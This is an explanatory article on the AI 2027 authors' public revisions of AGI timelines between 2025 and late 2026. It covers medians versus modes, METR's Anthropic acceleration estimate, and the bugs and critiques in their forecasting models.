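# Publicly revising forecasts of when AGI or AI catastrophe will arrive

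## What counts as revising a forecast of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Some researchers who expected it in the late 2020s have since changed their dates in public. The best documented case began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Over the next nine months, members of its team announced later dates, and in April 2026 they moved to earlier ones. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027 as the date of the "intelligence explosion", its term for a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems.

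The forecast dates moved later and then back. But a forecast of 2027 did not mean the same thing in November 2026 as it had in April 2025, and explaining the difference requires looking at the parts of such a forecast separately.

### What a timeline contains

Forecasters in this field use *timeline* to mean an estimate of when an AI milestone will arrive. A complete timeline includes the milestone, a probability distribution over dates (such as a chance for each year), and the condition under which those probabilities hold. Many timelines are incomplete. In 2026, for example, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued over a forecast that gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, with AGI defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The forecast included no condition.

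The milestone is often something narrower than AGI. In *Timelines Forecast*, the technical supplement behind the 2027 date, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast a "superhuman coder". They define this as a system that an AI company could run with 5% of its computing power in 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the system to decide which experiments are worth running. The thresholds are open to dispute, but people could later debate whether a system had met them, which is harder with vaguer milestones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to propose what Anthropic's "powerful AI" would be able to automate, and invites corrections from anyone who knows better.

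Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumed no pandemic, nuclear war or similar catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious break in supply chains. The team's later forecasts were less clear about their assumptions. In an appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead admitted that they had left it unclear whether they were forecasting the real world, including political slowdowns, or a world where AI develops without such slowdowns. Their supplementary materials implied the real world, but some of them had been assuming the opposite. They decided to forecast progress "as fast as is technically feasible". If a government stops the work, a forecast with that condition can still be right even though AGI doesn't arrive, so it is a poor answer for readers who want to know what will happen.

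Most of the misunderstandings start with the distribution. Suppose a forecaster holds the belief in this table, whose figures are an invention for illustration:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 10% | 15% |
| 2027 | 18% | 33% |
| 2028 | 15% | 48% |
| 2029 | 11% | 59% |
| 2030 | 8% | 67% |
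| Later | 33% | 100% |

The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2027, though the forecaster gives it only an 18% chance. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The cumulative probability reaches 48% at the end of 2028, so the median falls early in 2029. If two journalists ask for a date, this forecaster can truthfully tell one 2027 and the other 2029 without changing any belief.

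Real timelines are lopsided in the same way. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median is about two and a half years after his 10% date, but his 90% date is four decades after his median. Delays can be longer than time savings because no step can take less than zero time.

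The mode and median can be far apart even for a single step. In April 2025 Lifland estimated how long it would take to make a capable AI coder cheap and fast enough to count as superhuman. His median was 6.9 months, with an 80% range of 1 to 48 months. He and Jurkovic modelled such steps with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The mode of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Here σ is about 1.5, so the most likely duration is around three weeks.

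This matters for *scenario forecasts*, which are detailed stories of one possible future that their authors offer as plausible or most likely, not as certain. A story has to give each event, such as the arrival of a superhuman coder, a date rather than a probability. An author who always chooses the most likely next event will tend to write a future that moves faster than the author expects. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario period by period and called it their "best guess" and one of many possible futures. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander presented it as the sequel to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which Alexander thought a reader could mistake for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Readers who had seen that recommendation could be excused for taking the new scenario as a flat prediction.

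### Update, correction, retraction, softening

An *update* is a new estimate prompted by new evidence, and the old estimate may have been reasonable when the forecaster made it. Kokotajlo and Lifland made one in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the organisation Kokotajlo founded to write *AI 2027*. They brought their dates forward because AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous few months than they had expected. A *correction* fixes a claim that was already wrong when the forecaster made it. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic left a step of a formula out of their simulation code, and according to a December 2025 note in their forecast, this shifted the model's median by about nine months.

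A *retraction* withdraws a claim and tells people to stop relying on it. For example, a forecaster might write, "Please don't cite my 2027 date any more, I no longer trust the method behind it." *Softening* means restating a claim more vaguely or less confidently without saying that it has changed. For example, a forecaster who wrote "AGI by 2027" might now write "very capable systems in the coming years" without mentioning the earlier post.

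Real cases can be harder to classify. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a dated note to the front page of AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The April 2025 supplement had already given medians for the superhuman coder: Lifland's final judgment was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Because the note restated something already on the record, "clarification" is a fairer word for it than "softening", though someone who remembered only the title could take it for the latter. It was not a retraction either, since the scenario stayed up.

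A month later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the whole model, a change that is harder to classify. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the authors now expected less speedup of AI research before that point. The change could be a response to evidence, a correction of an earlier misjudgment, or some of both.

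The return to 2027 has the same mixture. It followed a report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues read the report as implying that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They concluded that the model was wrong and listed possible reasons. They may well be right, but unlikely events sometimes happen, and one surprise isn't enough to tell whether the model was wrong.

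### The same year with a different meaning

The claim behind a forecast can also change while the headline year stays the same. The year may now refer to a different milestone or statistic, depend on a different condition, or represent a different person's view.

The milestone can differ from one forecast to the next. The supplement of April 2025 was about superhuman coders. The November 2026 post is mainly about the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. SAR is a harder target because it includes choosing what to research. The same post gives separate odds, between 35% and 65% depending on the forecaster, that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI, the team's working definition of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive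 tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of that month's forecasts, the blogger Zvi warned that "different people are talking about different things".

The statistic also changed. The 2025 forecast gave 2027 as the mode, the single most likely year, which can still be unlikely. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR "will likely arrive" in 2027, meaning a probability above 50%. The "return" to 2027 is therefore a stronger claim than the original forecast, because it gives a harder milestone a higher probability in the same year.

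A forecaster can have several medians for the same event, so each one needs a label. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2027 in one model, 2028 in another and 2030 in his all-things-considered forecast, which is a forecaster's final judgment after adjusting a model's result. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project also lists the date a model produces when every input is set to its median value. That date looks like a median but can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations. AI Futures Project also complains in the post about newspapers that compared an old mode with a new median.

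The condition changed less. In 2025 and again in November 2026, the team excluded a deliberate slowdown, and the confusion in between was mostly about what the team had meant all along.

It also matters whose forecast it is, because members of the *AI 2027* team disagree with one another. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's, under the same condition, was January 2030. The professional forecasters whose views appeared in the April 2025 supplement had a median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, three years after Lifland's. By November 2026 all the forecasters in the team's post had converged on 2027 for SAR, but people outside the team had not. Zvi put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter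 tasks in real work than such forecasts assume.

### Arrival and catastrophe

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is different from a forecast of whether it will cause a catastrophe, and a later arrival date does not by itself lower the chance of catastrophe. If the forecaster in the table also thinks AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it comes (another invented figure), the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 and leads to catastrophe is 59% times 20%, or about 12%. If every date in the table moves two years later, that chance drops to 33% times 20%, or about 7%, but the long-run chance of catastrophe is still 20%. Extra years might reduce that 20% if people use them to make AI safer, but that is a separate judgment that needs its own argument.

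Headlines tend to merge forecasts of advanced AI with forecasts of catastrophe. When the team announced later dates in January 2026, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". But HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of the same article, reported that the new forecast put superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) around 2034 and didn't estimate when AI might destroy humanity.

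Forecasts that move earlier need the same care. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) printed statements from Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano next to each other. Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion would come in 2027. Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government. The first statement is about arrival and the second is about catastrophe, so a person could accept either and reject the other.

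Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The METR report changed his view strongly on timing but only moderately on acceleration, so a single piece of evidence can shift the two estimates by different amounts.

### Why revisions carry so much weight here

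Weather forecasters can check a forecast within a day and compare it with thousands of earlier days, but AGI forecasters have no such record. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and thought their own subject was a larger departure from past cases.

Feedback is also slow. If 2027 ends without AGI, that does little to discredit the forecaster in the table, who gave that outcome a 67% chance. The forecaster should then drop the years that have passed and scale up the remaining chances so that they again add to 100%. This moves the mode to 2028 and the median from early 2029 to about December 2030, though the only new evidence is that AGI has not arrived. For years, then, outsiders have little to judge a forecaster by except partial signs of progress and how the forecaster revises.

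Some people make plans based on the forecast dates. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need "the money" within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. The AI Futures Project includes the remark in its history of his forecasts. Zvi advises against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. This is sound advice for an organisation that can hedge, but someone deciding whether to start a six-year degree would find it harder to follow both parts.

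## How did the AI 2027 authors' dates move between 2025 and late 2026?

Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median date for AGI of about 2070. His date got earlier for most of the next six years, and in February 2024 he wrote that he would need his money within about three years. Lifland's median was still 2060 in 2021. The later dates that made headlines in the winter after *AI 2027* came out reversed about four years of each forecaster's shift toward earlier dates.

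AI Futures Project compiled the record in January 2026 from old posts, survey answers and entries on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Some of it is guesswork, including the 2070 date for Kokotajlo in 2018. He had given a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and the team inferred a median that might fit. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. That point need not coincide with AGI, so a change of milestone may partly explain why this date is twenty years earlier than his previous one.

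Lifland at first favoured late dates, partly because he thought AI safety attracted people who favoured early ones. In July 2022 he moved his forecast ten years earlier because AI systems had done far better than he expected on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He says he forgets exactly why his forecast had reached 2038 by January 2024, and he attributes a further three-year shift partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Those people may have had good arguments, but spending time with them was not itself new evidence about AI.

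The tables list each man's medians by the date he stated them. Rows with different milestones do not form one series, because the Automated Coder (AC) covers only coding, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers all of AI research, and TED-AI covers nearly all cognitive work. The team treats rows labeled "AGI" as forecasts of TED-AI.

**Daniel Kokotajlo**

| Date of statement | Milestone | Median | Stated reason |
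|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human–machine parity | About 2070 (inferred) | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | Human-level machine intelligence | About 2050 (inferred) | None recorded |
| November 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 | None recorded |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | None recorded, though he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
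| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | None stated beside the date |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | None stated beside the date |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About 1.5 years sooner than in January | Same |
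| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | Three forecasting methods with similar results |
| August 2026 | SAR | Around the end of 2028 | Same model |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

**Eli Lifland**

| Date of statement | Milestone | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | Distrust of early dates from people in the field |
| July 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Unexpectedly high scores on MATH and MMLU |
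| January 2024 | AGI | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* model, and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2031 | The finished model, discounted for possible flaws |
| July 2025 | AGI | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
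| November 2025 | AGI | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | January 2035 | The new model, moved 1.5 years earlier |
| January 2026 | AC | Early 2032 | The new model, moved 1.5 years later |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About 1.5 years sooner than in January | Same |
| August 2026 | AC | January 2030 | New forecasting methods, plus an allowance for unknown flaws |
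| August 2026 | SAR | About 2030 | Same model |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

### Later dates: February 2025 to January 2026

Kokotajlo began pushing his forecast back two months before *AI 2027* came out. In February 2025 he moved his median, which had been 2027 since late 2022, to 2028. He credited Lifland and Jurkovic's argument that an AI system can do well on benchmarks and still be some way from doing the job. He added that he was probably receptive to it because of a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

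AI 2027 kept its dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would be "annoying", as Scott Alexander explained in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and he suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would go more slowly. The team had therefore already said at launch that 2027 was early, though in a blog post that probably fewer people read than the scenario.

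Both men moved their dates later again over the summer. Lifland went from 2031 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the model and evidence of "downlift", which is AI tools slowing programmers down. Kokotajlo reached the end of 2029 in August. In November he posted that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", but this change had mostly happened by August.

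The foreword of *AI 2027* has included the note about modal years since 22 November. The note still carries that date but now links to forecasts from January 2026, so Kokotajlo and colleagues must have edited it later.

The AI Futures Model came out on 31 December. Lifland had seen its intermediate results and had already moved to 2035 in November. In the January clarification, his date for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his date for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the second stage too slow because it left out AI's effect on hardware research and on the wider economy. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was then December 2030, the latest he had given since early 2020.

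### Earlier dates: April and August 2026

Three months later both men had moved their forecasts earlier. Most of the reasons AI Futures Project gave in April concerned METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had revised its measurements, and the new trend was steeper. Newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

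A small change in doubling time moves the date a long way. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is ten doublings short of the horizon AC requires. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old pace and 40 at the new one, which is 15 months less. Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement itself, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks at an 80% success rate. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The real model is more complicated because growth can speed up, but the total of about 21 months is roughly the size of the shift he announced, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

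METR's measurements supported the faster doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement on his own judgment because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and Lifland's date moved about as far without that change. The team also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated.

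In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying advanced AI rather than a new forecast. In November Lifland and colleagues linked to it when they called for an international agreement.

The update of 16 August changed the method more than the dates. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team preferred, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level that counts as AC:

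months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of 5 months. On those estimates, AC would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The full model, in which AI also speeds up its own development, gave an earlier date, and his final median was November 2027.

The present-day uplift is the weakest of Kokotajlo's three numbers. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had put theirs at about 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo chose a value between the two. If his other two numbers stay fixed, an uplift of 1.2 puts AC in May 2029 and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

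All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less encouraging than it would be if the methods were independent, because each forecaster chose the inputs to all three. The team conceded that its members might have unconsciously leaned towards values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

### The update of 10 November

The next change came less than three months later and was much larger. The biggest single influence on the new forecast was a report on Anthropic that METR had published on 5 November. Kokotajlo moved his median for SAR from around the end of 2028 to 2027. Lifland also moved his to 2027, from what Zvi quotes him as saying was about 2030. This was Lifland's largest change since *AI 2027* appeared.

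According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

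METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues used these figures to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. As a rough check, progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. They stressed that this is more significant than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making engineers 1.7 times as fast usually speeds up overall progress by less than that.

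Since the August model had given this less than a 4% chance, the team tried several simpler methods. One extrapolates AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line at the recent pace and puts SAR in July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated and gives late 2027. A third extends employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up and gives mid-2028.

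The team also kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, which gave a median SAR date of February 2027. That result should be treated with caution because it relies on a small and unusual minority of simulations from a model the team had just concluded was wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later again. The straight-line method supports 2027 better because it doesn't assume further acceleration.

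In April the team thought events were moving about 65% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, and in August 70–90% as fast. Both figures averaged over many of the scenario's predictions. In November it said that reality was five months ahead of the scenario, but this comparison covered only how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How firm is the 1.7?

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on choices that another analyst could reasonably make differently. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

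If the right figure is 1.4 and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. November's evidence would then not have surprised a well-informed forecaster, and the case for discarding the August model would be much weaker.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the work and was not confident. Employees informally estimated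 that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the findings, as saying that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

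Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

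KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with a company promoting its own speed, although Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to look fast. The redactions are a reason to give METR's number less weight, but they don't show that it is too high.

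The number was also less surprising than the 4% suggests. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and one of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. These are estimates of total acceleration, so they aren't directly comparable with the team's 1.7 for AI's share. Still, anyone following the estimates had reason to doubt the August forecast before November.

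The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle the question, because a company can also buy more staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If spending explains a larger share than METR guessed, the 1.7 figure should be lower, and there is less reason to expect AI progress to keep speeding up further progress.

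### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's main evidence comes from other companies. In September and November, OpenAI published figures on how often its AI systems succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. In Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI number is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

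Part of that gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times. That is at most about two doublings, which would take eight months at one doubling every four months. Naam's stronger point is that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or the METR trend implied.

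OpenAI's figures show how much AI can do unaided, while METR estimated how much faster a whole company is moving, so the figures don't refute METR's estimate. Infobae's account of the report is consistent with both. It says that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress. AI could speed up a laboratory considerably by doing many short tasks, each checked by a person.

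The data are stronger evidence against the forecast that the team built on METR's estimate. SAR requires automated researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI, and systems that reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about sixteen minutes seem far from that. If an automated researcher had to complete projects of one working week at the same success rate (the authors set no such threshold), task length would have to grow from sixteen minutes to forty hours, which is about seven doublings. For that to happen before the end of 2027, task length at OpenAI would have to double about every two months from November 2026, twice as fast as Kokotajlo's April estimate for the benchmark trend.

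## What was wrong in the AI 2027 models, and how did the authors say so?

New evidence explains only some of the changes in the *AI 2027* team's dates. Mistakes in the team's first model made 2027 look too likely, and it fixed many of them after outsiders read the code. The second model, published in December 2025, may have been wrong in the opposite direction.

### How the April 2025 model worked

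Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one starts from METR's time horizon. In early 2025, the best model on METR's chart had an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Each forecaster estimated how fast that task length was doubling, how long it would have to be for a superhuman coder, and how much longer it would take to make the system cheap and fast enough. Jurkovic put the required length at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years.

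The other method started from the date when the forecasters expected AI to match the best humans on RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills. They then added time for each difference between the benchmark and real work, such as the size and complexity of software projects. Both methods then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

The shape of the growth curve had a large effect on the result. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, and the forecasters' median for that time was 4.5 months. But Lifland gave a 45% weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling then takes about 4 months, the third about 3.6, and the time needed for n doublings is

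4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. At 45 months the time horizon is infinite, which means AI can complete any task a person can, no matter how long the person would need.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the team's model. Much of it concerned the faster curve. The team had argued that long tasks require similar skills, so going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. It had also pointed out that recent doublings were quicker than earlier ones. titotal thought the first argument was underdeveloped and that other explanations, including a temporary speedup, fitted the quicker doublings just as well. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves, each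 with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements. Both matched the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after finishing them, and the team had also counted this in favour of the faster curve, when it should have counted against it. If the delay before release is shrinking, a chart arranged by release date makes progress look faster than it is.

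titotal also showed that the faster curve barely responds to its starting point. The table gives the time each curve needs to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out any help from AI.

| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 6 years | About 3 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | About 19.5 years | About 3 years 9 months |

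An AI system that could only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds would be useless, but on the faster curve it would be only about eight months behind a system that could do 15-minute tasks.

The team chose a ceiling for RE-Bench scores and fitted an S-shaped curve to past results, which had AI matching the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation did not use that result. It used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The hand-set dates also conflicted with the time-horizon trend. If growth was exponential, Lifland's inputs implied that progress would almost stop for two years and then resume.

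The fourth complaint was about a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed the time horizon rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it and pointed out that new AI models were landing on the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". But the curve did not come from running the forecasting model, and it did not resemble a typical run.

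Finally, titotal ran the model backwards in time. If AI speeds up research slightly today, the speed-up factor a few years ago, when AI was less useful, should have been close to 1, meaning no effect. The code gave about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research down.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland first replied in a comment, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. He admitted several mistakes, apologised for putting an updated model on the website without announcing it, and wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median. He later added a note that it plausibly would.

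The full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025. It attributes the strange figure for 2022 to a bug. Lifland had estimated that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. To fill in the values between, the code multiplied the whole speed-up by a constant factor at each step, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to multiply only the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5 and is about 0.87 halfway, so research should have been 1.87 times as fast at that point. The error made the speed-up far too large in the middle of the forecast. Fixing it moved the model's median nine months later, and Lifland took responsibility for missing the bug.

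Other changes moved the median further. They came mainly from two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and partly from the team itself. With Lifland's inputs, these changes and the bug fix together moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty scheme it had advertised for critics.

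Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 from the beginning, because he thought whatever the model left out was more likely to delay the date than bring it forward. The corrected model's result was therefore close to his existing forecast, which did not move by the same 27 months. The corrections were one reason he moved his median for AGI by two years in July.

The team apologised for the graph too. While preparing the reply, it had found a further bug. It had meant to make each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier, but the code did this for each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm*. As a result, the curve rose faster through 2025 than nearly all the model's runs. The team argued that it had therefore understated its case, since AI models that kept up with this curve were ahead of a typical run. That is a fair point about those results, but readers who took the curve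 for the model's output still mistakenly thought they were watching a test of the forecast.

The team mostly agreed with titotal about RE-Bench. They said they had kept this part of the model because they were short of time, and they dropped it from the next version. They added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful in April, before so many people had read the scenario. They denied that their description had misrepresented the code, but edited several passages they agreed were unclear.

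The faster-than-exponential curve remained, and Lifland now thought he should have given it more than 45%. He offered two arguments. The first is that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The second develops the team's original argument. Very long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. A system that does these things well enough for a thousand-year project needs to learn little more for a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge.

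Both arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends upwards, but the forecast depends on it bending soon. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. He tested this intuition by estimating how hard successive doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied. They implied that each doubling needs about 7% less effort than the last as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks, and about 30% less from weeks to years. He didn't claim this was strong evidence.

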